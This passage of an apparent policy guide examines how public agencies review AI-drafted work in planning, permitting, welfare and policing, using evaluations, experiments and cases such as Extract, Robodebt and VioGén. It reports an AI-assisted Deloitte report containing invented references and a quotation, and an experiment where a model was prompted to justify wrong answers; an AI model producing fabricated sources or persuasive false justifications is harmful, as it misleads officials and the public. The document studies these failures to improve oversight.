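Evaluators who had helped develop the tool liked it. Among those who started using it later, many with long experience found it very useful, but others struggled with it or lost confidence after seeing errors, mostly minor mistakes and false alerts. Marques and colleagues recommend giving reluctant reviewers extra attention so that they become more tolerant of small errors. That makes sense for someone who ignores a good tool because it misspelt a name. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, the sceptics missed fewer errors, so a manager should find out what the doubters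 have seen before trying to persuade them to trust the tool.

### Turning old planning maps into data

Extraction is harder when the information is a shape on a map. English councils hold roughly 190,000 to 240,000 records of restrictions on land use, many of them on paper or in scanned files. They cover conservation areas, trees protected from felling without permission, and places where owners have lost certain rights to build (under Article 4 directions). Extract, a government tool, reads a scanned record, finds its map, aligns it with a modern one and traces the protected area or trees. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026), a post by the UK's housing ministry, announced in June that every English planning authority could use the tool free.

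The government's Incubator for AI, which built the tool with the ministry, tested it on 413 records that people had already digitised. Its report, *Extract evaluation* (2026), concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution" and that users must review and correct its drafts. It estimates that only minor edits will be enough in 59 to 72 percent of cases. Results varied a great deal by type of record, and sometimes between runs on the same document:

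| Type of record | Estimated share mapped well | Good on all three runs | Poor on all three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservation areas | 81–89% | 79% | 12% |
| Tree preservation orders | 58–72% | 56% | 26% |
| Article 4 directions | 40–58% | 39% | 42% |

A council can use these differences to plan its reviewers' time. It can expect to redraw many Article 4 directions and may decide to draw some by hand instead. Running the tool twice and comparing the results would reveal some bad drafts, because 14 percent of the records came out well on some runs and badly on others. The comparison would help less with the 22 percent that came out badly every time, if the tool puts them in the same wrong place on each run.

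"Mapped well" is also a looser standard than a council needs. For tree preservation orders, it means at least 80 percent of the trees and zones are roughly in the right place, and a tree can be up to 10 metres off. In a street of terraced houses, that can put a protected oak in the neighbour's garden. The reviewer has to check which plot each tree stands on, even when the map looks right.

The tool recorded dates more accurately than people did. It correctly captured the date on which a council made a tree preservation order in 93 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for the existing records. Most of the difference came from fields that staff had left blank. The tool's occasional mistakes came when the document didn't contain the right date and it chose another date from the document instead. A reviewer who only checks that the date appears in the document will approve these mistakes,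 so reviewers should also check what the date refers to.

The ministry's launch post compares up to two hours of manual work with two minutes for Extract. The evaluation also measured human review and found that users took between 5 and 20 minutes to review and correct a record, even with a good draft. It estimates that Extract saves about half the time overall, or 260 hours instead of 515 for a council with 600 records, but reports low confidence in these figures because few users were observed.

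The launch post also quotes a Stoke-on-Trent official who found the extracted data "100% accurate" in what he called a small sample. The evaluation includes a map, also from Stoke-on-Trent, that the tool could not place at all because it showed no road names.

Mistakes in these records can affect decisions much later. According to Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, written for councils in the early trials, Extract is exempt from the UK's public register of government algorithms because it doesn't assist "a decision-making process with public effect". But the ministry expects the data to help officers decide faster and to give applicants automated guidance. If a reviewer approves a boundary that is one street off, an officer may rely on it years later without seeing the original map.

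### When the reviewer's summary matches the AI's

The Portuguese researchers also built a tool for a second programme, which funds companies' expansion abroad. Applications run to more than 50 pages, and evaluators saw summarising them as the biggest bottleneck. GPT-4o now drafts a summary, which the evaluator can edit.

Marques and colleagues compared the AI's summaries with those evaluators had written for 50 old applications without AI, and for 11 new ones with the AI draft in front of them. The average cosine similarity, a measure on which a score near 1 means two texts have nearly the same content, rose from 0.77 without the draft to 0.99 with it. Three other measures, which count shared words and phrases, rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Evaluators who had the draft evidently kept most of its wording instead of describing the applications in their own words.

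The researchers see this as a "substantial gain in alignment quality" and say that the tool helps evaluators standardise their work. It may well do so, since good drafts need little rewriting and summaries in the same format are easier to compare. But an evaluator who pasted in every draft unread would score a perfect 1. Nor does the score show whether she made an important correction. Changing a company's expected export revenue from €1.5 million to €150,000 could reverse the funding decision, but it would hardly affect the similarity of two five-paragraph texts.

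The agency needs to know what evaluators should have changed in a draft to tell whether they are standardising their work or rubber-stamping it. It could plant a mistake in some of the drafts, such as a wrong revenue figure or a missing sentence about a company's dependence on one customer, and correct it before anyone makes a funding decision. Evaluators who are standardising their work will fix the mistakes and leave the rest of the text alone, while those who are rubber-stamping will leave the mistakes in.

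Planted mistakes test only for problems that somebody thought of. The agency should also ask a second evaluator to read some applications without the draft and list the ten facts that matter most for the decision. If the AI-assisted summaries contain as many of those facts as the summaries evaluators used to write alone, the tool has not made the summaries worse.

The same programme also tested the model on old applications that evaluators had judged without AI. The model sorted the companies' planned activities into marketing and organisational ones, and its labels matched the applicants' own about 90 percent of the time but the evaluators' only about 70 percent. The model may tend to accept applicants' descriptions that an evaluator is supposed to question. A permit officer should watch for the same tendency when AI summarises a developer's account of the traffic that a new warehouse will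 cause.

#### Summaries of public comments

Transport and planning departments also use AI to sort the public's comments on a proposal into themes. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes two tests of its tool. In a blind test, the department compared the tool's themes with those of human analysts. In a live pilot, reviewers could see and amend the tool's analysis, and the department compared the original with the amended version. An agency that runs both tests can compare how closely people agree with the tool in each. If agreement is far higher when reviewers have seen the output, either the tool has persuaded them with good analysis or they are just going along with it. Having a third person judge a sample can help show which.

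Very high agreement between a reviewer and an AI tool can also be a warning sign. Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool* quotes the Department for Transport as saying that comparisons with human analyses are "inherently contestable", partly because human analyses vary in quality, so a perfect score is often practically unachievable. If careful people working separately never agree completely, a reviewer who always agrees with the tool may not be making an independent judgment.

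The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found that an AI tool's sorting of responses to a consultation on disability benefits was closer to human reviewers' sorting than the reviewers' were to each other's. The evaluation covered 87,738 responses reviewed by 125 people. This comparison is sensible if reviewers don't see the tool's answers, but if they all start from the same AI draft, the result is almost guaranteed. Each reviewer's version differs from the draft only by her own changes, while two reviewers' versions differ by both sets of changes.

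Local planners have found more ordinary problems. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports on PlanAI, which cut the analysis time in a first trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. When five more authorities tried it, planners in the London borough of Greenwich found that it had linked some comments to the wrong policies. Some of the reports on themes did not at first distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few.

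Some authorities took two to three weeks to prepare the data and repeat the analysis until it was usable. Greenwich had 3,000 comments, and rereading them all at 20 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, which would use up most of the saving. The planners could instead use ordinary software to count the comments on each theme, then read a random few hundred to check which themes the tool had assigned. They should also read every comment it left without a theme, since an unusual objection may be the most important one.

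### Drafting the finding

US agencies are under the most pressure to automate environmental review. Before a federal agency approves a major project, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires it to study the effects, often in a long environmental impact statement. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to make maximum use of technology in this work. The *Permitting Technology Action Plan* from the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) sets out how. Its requirements include automated project screening and automated analysis of public comments, according to Construction Dive.

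Some AI document processing replaces clerical work that people do badly and software can probably do better. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* quotes an official who said that staff had to copy and paste information for every federal bridge permit, which was producing errors.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and OpenAI tested whether AI coding agents could draft sections of impact statements. They used 102 test cases from statements published by 19 agencies, with tasks set by 19 subject experts. According to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026), the results were promising but the systems "still require human oversight". The test measured how well AI drafts but not how well an agency's biologists would catch mistakes in those drafts, so it can't show how safe AI drafting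 is when combined with human review.

Suppose an AI tool drafts a finding that a new road will not harm any rare plants, and cites a survey that found none. The reviewer confirms that the survey found none. The survey still doesn't support the finding if it was done in January, when the plants were underground. A botanist would ask about the date at once if she had to reach the conclusion herself, but she could easily miss it while checking that each sentence has a source. She should therefore write down her conclusion and the two or three facts it rests on before she opens the draft. Alternatively, the agency can have the tool collect the surveys and leave the finding to her.

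A mistake in summarising comments can become a legal problem, because US courts can find against an agency that failed to consider relevant ones. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), which covers AI for this task, warns of litigation and lost public trust if agencies misconstrue or ignore people's concerns. An agency should record which official read each substantial objection, because a list of themes won't show that anyone read the objections themselves.

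The US Environmental Protection Agency plans to use AI to draft enforcement actions in its lead paint programme. According to the National Law Review, the agency says that the final determination "is inherently a government function". An official will therefore make the decision, but may sign a penalty drafted by the software without looking at the photographs and leases.

#### Checking plans against the rules

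MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a prototype AI tool for the most routine planning decisions in England, such as those on extensions and conservatories. Google DeepMind and the AI firm Faculty developed it, and three councils began testing it in May 2026. The tool finds the policies and constraints that apply to a site, such as a conservation area, and helps the officer reach a decision. The ministry wants to cut the processing time from eight weeks to four, and its long-term goal is "near instant" processing of routine decisions. It promises that a planning officer will always be involved.

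The promise and the goal will be hard to reconcile, because an officer can't study drawings instantly. If the ministry ever reaches its goal, her role in routine cases will have to be reduced to a click or moved elsewhere, such as to sampling or appeals. Until then, the tool's most dangerous mistake is leaving a relevant policy off its list. She can quickly spot an irrelevant policy on the list, but nothing on the screen will alert her to a missing one. Completing a fixed checklist of the council's main constraints from the map would give her a chance to notice the omission.

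Tools that check building plans against the building code can also copy a figure correctly when it is the wrong measurement, as with a setback measured from the kerb. For example, a tool may copy a staircase's width from the drawing when the code counts only the clear width between the handrails. The examiner should therefore decide whether the staircase complies before seeing the tool's result.

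### References that did not exist

A finding can look well supported even when its sources don't exist. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed Australia's system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations, in a report that cost the employment department (DEWR) about AU$440,000. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) found that the report contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The case concerns welfare, not infrastructure, but engineering firms write similar reports for permit offices.

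The report, dated 4 July, had passed through both the firm and the department by the time it was published, but people outside them brought the errors to light. Emails that DEWR later released show that a journalist contacted the department after a welfare academic raised concerns about many errors, including references to a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Another email, in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*, shows that on 27 August the journalist's newspaper questioned the court cases that the report cited.

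The department put a corrected version online. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. According to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government*, the new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, which the first had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, describes five cases in which AI-generated text or references embarrassed governments.

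These errors were among the easiest to catch in document work. Checking whether a book exists takes about a minute, so a clerk could check a report with 140 references in under two and a half hours. The people who approved the report probably read it for its argument and trusted the footnotes, as most people do with a professional report. An agency therefore has to assign a named person to check the references.

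After checking that a reference exists, the reviewer should open it at the cited page and check whether it supports the sentence, because a model can cite a real study for a claim it doesn't make. She can do this for every reference behind a finding and for a random sample of the others. The agency should require consultants to disclose where they used AI and to attach the relevant page of each source. A second AI model can also look for missing sources, but it shouldn't be the only check.

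### One permit application

Suppose a homeowner applies to build a two-storey extension at the back of her house. The city uses AI to read the form and drawings, compare them with its records and draft the decision letter. The details and thresholds below are invented, and a real city would need to adapt them to its own code.

| Item | What the tool does | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner, address and plot number | Compares the form with the land register | Automatic if they match, with a sample; a person if they don't |
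| Fee and designer's licence number | Compares them with the payment and licence records | Automatic if they match, with a sample; a person if they don't |
| Required drawings | Looks for each sheet on a list | Sampled if complete; a person before the city rejects anything as incomplete |
| Dimensions | Copies each one and links it to the drawing | Always a person if within 10 percent of a legal limit; otherwise sampled |
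| Floods, protected trees and conservation areas | Searches the city's maps | Always a person if anything lies within 50 metres; otherwise sampled |
| Sheets it can't read | Marks them "not read" | Always a person |
| Structure and fire escape | Collects the relevant sheets, without a verdict | Always a qualified examiner |
| Neighbours' objections | Groups them by subject | Always a person, who reads the originals |
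| Decision letter | Drafts it after the examiner has recorded her decision and reasons | Always a person, who opens every source it cites |

The form and the drawing both give the height of the extension as 7.9 metres, and the limit is 8 metres. The Portuguese system would have marked the matching values "No Verification Needed". Here the height goes to the examiner because it is so close to the limit. She opens the drawing and sees that the architect measured from a new terrace, which is 60 centimetres above the original ground. The code requires heights to be measured from the original ground, so the true height is 8.5 metres and the design doesn't comply. She writes down the rule and the sheet number, and asks the owner for a revised drawing before considering a refusal.

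The fields that passed automatically still need to be tested. If the city receives 300 such applications a month, it can pick 15 at random after the examiners have finished. A second examiner then fills in those fields from the original documents, without seeing the tool's values or the first examiner's work. If each application has 24 automatically passed fields, the second examiner fills in 360, which takes about three hours at half a minute each. If 1 percent of the passed fields are wrong, the sample should contain three or four errors.

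In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator (ICO) similarly recommends testing a review process on a sample of decisions and logging when reviewers override the system and what they considered. The log is most useful if it separates the four tasks. Ten corrections to misspelt names and ten to wrongly measured heights look the same in a monthly total, but the name errors may only call for better scans, while the height errors may mean the city should reopen permits it has already issued.

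The city can use the sample results to decide where to add or reduce checks. If a year of samples contains no wrong addresses but several misread dimensions, the city can check fewer addresses and send every dimension within 20 percent of a limit to an examiner.

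## Setting up the reviewer's job

The examiner who noticed the raised terrace needed time to open the drawing, the training to know where the code measures height from, and the authority to send the design back. An agency decides whether a reviewer has these when it sets up her job. It sometimes does so without realising, for example when someone picks a daily target or makes one button bigger than the other.

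### Who reviews

Skill at the underlying task matters most, but people who are good at a task may dislike checking an AI's work all day. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, and to make sure borderline cases were fair.

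Twelve people are a small sample, and the checks people enjoy aren't necessarily the ones that catch errors. Someone still has to review randomly selected cases, which is dull. But an agency can share that work among reviewers, let them do some assessments of their own each week, and give them half an hour together to compare difficult cases. Workshop participants wanted contact with other reviewers and a clear account of what they were responsible for.

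The EDPS treats stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours as conditions for effective oversight. Its cautionary example is social media, where large companies often outsource moderation to subcontractors whose staff must judge disturbing material within seconds. A county that hires temporary damage checkers through a contractor should pay them by the hour, because paying per label would give them a similar reason to hurry.

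The EDPS also wants training to include real examples of the tool's failures, because there is evidence that seeing failures reduces automation bias. Reviewers should learn which kind of mistake does more harm and what to do when they find one. Their manager should preferably not be the person who has promised a date for clearing the backlog.

### How many cases an hour

The EDPS asks for "appropriate and sufficient time" but doesn't specify how much, because the time needed depends on the question. In its example, a reviewer looking at a photograph of someone driving needs much less time to confirm that the person is driving than to decide whether the picture shows an offence.

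An agency therefore has to measure. It can give its reviewers about 50 typical cases with known answers, some of them wrong, on the screen they will use at work and without a time limit. It should leave out the times for checks in which the reviewer missed the error, since a quick miss makes the work look faster than it is. It should also use the average and not the median, because a few long cases can take up much of a day. Then:

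Cases per day = minutes available for checking / (minutes per check + share of cases corrected × extra minutes per correction)

In an invented example, a permit office has 2,400 applications waiting, three reviewers and 20 working days. To clear the backlog, each reviewer would have to handle 40 applications a day. If a reviewer can spend five hours a day on checking, that leaves seven and a half minutes per application. But the timed test shows that a careful check takes 12 minutes, and that 15 percent of applications need a correction, which takes another 20 minutes. The average is therefore 15 minutes per application, so the quota should be 20 applications a day for each reviewer.

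At that rate, the three reviewers will finish 1,200 applications in the 20 days. The office can take 40 days, find three more reviewers, or choose which half gets a full review and record the rest as not reviewed. If it keeps the target of 40 applications a day for each reviewer, the reviewers will choose for themselves which ones to skim, and nobody will know which those were.

The quota should be a maximum, with no reward for exceeding it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, sent welfare recipients debt notices based on automated comparisons of their income records. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS blames this partly on performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

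### What to put on the screen

Reviewers can work faster if the screen helps them find the evidence, but some kinds of help make them worse at catching errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had created these by asking a language model for plausible mistakes.

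One group had the whole article as a PDF. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the AI's answer. The last group saw only an explanation by a language model. The researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, but it sometimes argued against a wrong answer instead. Participants in the last group believed that a different AI was checking the answer.

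| On the screen | Seconds per check | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole article | 46 | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 41% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates worked out from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate. The times cover correct judgments only.

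Overall accuracy was 86 percent with the article, 83 percent with the passages and 81 percent with the explanations, but these differences could be due to chance. A manager who looked only at speed and overall accuracy might therefore choose the explanations, even though people using them missed more than half of the errors. The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those with the article).

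These were laypeople who spent about 17 minutes on the task. An explanation that sets out evidence on both sides without a verdict might also do less harm. But explanations can mislead professionals too. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Passages look like the best choice, but people who saw them rejected 16 percent of the right answers, which would be a serious problem where errors are rarer. Suppose a permit tool extracts 1,000 values and gets 50 wrong. At the rates in the table, reviewers with passages would catch about 40 of the errors and reject about 150 correct values. Rejecting a value should therefore open the full document, so that the reviewer has to check it before changing anything. With this check, the work would take about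 11.6 hours, compared with 12.7 for reading the full document every time. An agency should time the whole procedure before it counts on saving much time.

Passages also suit some questions better than others. For simple facts, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article did better than those with explanations. They also seemed to do better than those with passages, though that difference could be chance. A permit reviewer checking a single dimension could see the relevant part of the drawing with a link to the full sheet, but she should start from the full sheet when checking a list of constraints. The screen should not show a green tick beside the tool's answer because, as the EDPS points out, even colours can encourage hasty approval.

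### Deciding before seeing the advice

A screen can also withhold the tool's answer until the reviewer has thought about the case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked the right ingredient to remove only 75 percent of the time.

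In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. There were three "cognitive forcing" designs. In one, participants decided first and could then change their answer; in another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion; in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64 percent followed it with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing ones. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 percent, but people without any AI got 49 percent of the same questions right. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy.

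The figures pool the three forcing designs, which did about equally well, so they don't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mainly correlational. Participants found the forcing designs more complex but were almost as willing to use them often as the other designs (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5, a difference that could be chance). Those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency should therefore not choose a screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer, and it should expect some complaints about the slower one.

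Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing it chose an expert panel's preferred answer in the end 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well, although the experiment was too small to rule out some loss from judging first. The trainees who judged first kept their advantage after they saw the advice, whereas the participants who rated guilt in Agudo and colleagues' experiment lost most of theirs.

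Designs that force people to think have also failed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such designs did not reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants decided first and then read why their choice was worse than the AI's. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation, perhaps because an argument against their own answer was more persuasive.

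A gentler version shows the AI's answer only when it contradicts the reviewer's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people contradicted by the AI kept their answer 84 percent of the time when they were right, but only 41 percent of the time when they were wrong. People seemed able to tell good objections from bad ones, though their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with the usual presentation.

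Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is worth the time when the decision takes judgement and a wrong approval could do serious harm, as with a bridge rating or a building's fire escape. It makes little sense for copying a licence number. The agency has to lower reviewers' daily quotas to allow for the extra time. If a full assessment takes 18 minutes instead of 12, a permit reviewer can do 13 applications a day instead of 20.

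Agudo and colleagues suggest that when the reviewer and the tool disagree, a third party, such as an auditor or a committee, should make the final decision. The third party should see both answers and the evidence, but not which answer came from the tool.

### When correcting takes more work than accepting

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues describe a screen with one button to confirm the rating and another to modify it. If an official modifies a rating, someone else has to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

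The extra work gives officials a reason to agree, though it may not be the main one, since they don't see that accuracy figure and may prefer to be cautious. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance on AI as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. Similarly, Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a replacement.

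Quotas can make the imbalance worse. If the permit office had left out correction time, it would have set the quota at 25 applications a day, or 12 minutes each. A reviewer who corrected 15 percent of the applications would fall 75 minutes behind every day, while a colleague who approved everything would finish on time.

The agency can make approving take a little more effort and make correcting take a little less. For example, the reviewer could approve a height by clicking on the place in the drawing that shows it. To reject it, she could choose a reason from a short list, then leave the full correction to someone else or make it later, in time that her quota allows for.

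Some decisions should still be harder to make one way than the other. For example, ruling out a possible crack in a critical bridge member should require an on-site inspection. If reporting the crack required a second signature, tired inspectors would have a reason to leave it out. An agency should decide which mistake it fears more and add the extra step before the decision that could lead to it.

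### Keeping the skill to disagree

The most direct evidence for Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can point out suspicious growths as doctors examine the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software.

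The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before and 30.0 percent after. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest decline, and it counted a different kind of finding from the Polish study.

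The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but using it did not clearly make them better at finding polyps on their own. A permit office should therefore not assume that new staff will learn to read plans by approving the tool's readings.

We do not know how far either result applies to infrastructure. An endoscopist who uses AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel. A sewer engineer who reviews only flagged segments no longer sees most of the footage, so her skill could fade faster. But some inspectors may have less skill to lose than their agencies believe. Experience did not help the inspectors at Purdue, perhaps because they had rarely learned what they had missed.

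Reviewers should therefore practice on cases with known answers. Each week, the agency can have them assess a few cases from scratch with the tool switched off, then show them the correct answers. It can use sewer pipes that a crew has since dug up, storm-damaged houses that an inspector has visited, and, for bridge inspectors, steel with known cracks. New staff should learn to do the whole assessment before they review the tool's, and the agency should test everyone before introducing the tool so that it can tell later whether their skill has declined. It also has to lower reviewers' quotas to make time for practice, or the practice will stop in the first busy month.

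### Authority to say no

Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. It also says some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

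A reviewer needs more options than "approve" and "change". She should be able to ask for a better photograph, answer "cannot tell", pass the case to a specialist, or hold a whole batch. If three damage labels in a row sit on the wrong roofs, correcting them one by one wastes her time and leaves the rest of the street wrong. The researchers at Dekle Beach were right to withhold every label made from the blurred imagery. A county checker should be able to do the same without first finding a manager, even if someone senior later decides to release the map.

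Managers should not set a target for either more or fewer overrides. If a reviewer has to explain every disagreement with the AI but never an agreement, she will soon learn that her manager prefers agreement.

### Who takes the blame

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

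She was at fault, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly. In a passage the EDPS quotes, M.C. Elish writes that jumping into an emergency at the last minute "is something humans do not do well". Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who fails at a job designed like this and takes all the blame.

Blaming the reviewer is unfair and leaves the cause in place. The EDPS compares it with "pilot error", a label that can hide poor training or a confusing cockpit. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage and why the procedures didn't help her respond in time. After the fracture on Interstate 40, Arkansas dismissed the inspector, but its report also called for changes to how the inspection programme was managed.

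An agency can reduce the risk by putting the following in the reviewer's job description:

- the errors she should catch, and those she cannot, such as indoor flooding in an aerial photograph;
- the most cases she may review in a day, with a rule that the rest go on record as "not reviewed";
- her right to override the tool or hold a batch without prior permission;
- paid hours for training and for practice without the tool;
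- a promise that, after an error, the agency will examine her workload, her screen and the tool before it considers discipline, which it will reserve for conduct such as approving files she never opened.

The contract with the vendor matters as well, since a clause that makes the user responsible for verifying every output can turn any failure of the tool into a failure of the reviewer. The agency should ask for:

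- a list of the tool's known weaknesses, and notice before every update;
- logs of what the reviewer saw, including the version of the tool;
- the right to suspend the tool without a penalty or a minimum payment;
- liability for defects that a competent reviewer could not have noticed in the time available.

Vendors may resist the last of these, and the agency's lawyers will have to check what local law allows. No contract can free a licensed engineer from responsibility for work she seals, so her job description should say that she may refuse to seal it.

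Suppose the permit examiner misses the terrace, and the homeowner builds an extension half a metre too tall. If the examiner had 15 minutes and never opened the drawing, her manager can fairly hold her responsible. If she had seven and a half minutes and a green tick beside "7.9 metres", the office should change the quota and the screen, because the next examiner would probably make the same mistake.

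## Testing whether the review has become a rubber stamp

A permit office that lowers its quota and redesigns its screen still has to find out whether its examiners now catch more errors. It usually already has the override rate, because the software logs every change, but that rate alone proves little, as records from three agencies show. All three are welfare or policing agencies, because comparable figures from infrastructure agencies are hard to find.

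### Poland, Michigan and Spain

Advisers in Poland's job centres changed only 0.58 percent of the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, takes the figure from ministry data published in 2015. To change a profile, an adviser had to type a justification, and the screen displayed a reminder that the system recorded every change. Interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 answers the adviser had to enter.

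AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the country's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. The quality of the profiles is therefore unlikely to explain why advisers accepted more than 99 percent of them. But neither source gives the share of profiles that were wrong, so a catch rate can't be calculated.

The log also left out much of the advisers' judgement, because they exercised that judgement before the algorithm produced a result. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness as an obstacle to work, so one adviser ticked "too much competition" when she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address. Some advisers made sure that a homeless person ended up in the group with the least support, whatever the score. A bridge inspector could do something similar by adjusting the defect codes until the software gives the rating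 she wants. An agency should therefore log changes to the inputs as well as to the output.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that its computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. These are the final figures, from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93 percent error rate that Crootof and colleagues and many others quote for the automatic findings comes from a count that covered only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

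The two groups of cases may have differed to begin with. The 44 percent isn't the investigators' failure rate, because the agency re-examined only cases that had ended in a penalty, which excludes any accusation an investigator had rejected. The figures do show that human review failed to stop almost 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed.

Many of those people had followed the rules they were given. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) listed the reasons for reversing cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of those cases, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in each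 of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who carefully repeated the calculation would have confirmed the accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

Spain's police use a tool called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported her partner or former partner will suffer further violence. Officers accept the score about 95 percent of the time, according to officials cited in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) gives the same figure, but Eticas had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 thesis. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas. The figure is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the Polish or Michigan figures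 and may be out of date.

The other 5 percent are not necessarily good corrections either. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as "low" and officers reduced it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. That reduction would be recorded in an override log as human judgement. In 2020, a Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry for the poor protection the woman received. Eticas says officers can only raise a score, so the rule may have changed, or practice may have differed from it.

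### What the override rate can prove

A reviewer can't correct an error without changing the output, so she can't catch more errors than she makes changes. This gives an upper limit:

Catch rate ≤ override rate / share of outputs that are wrong

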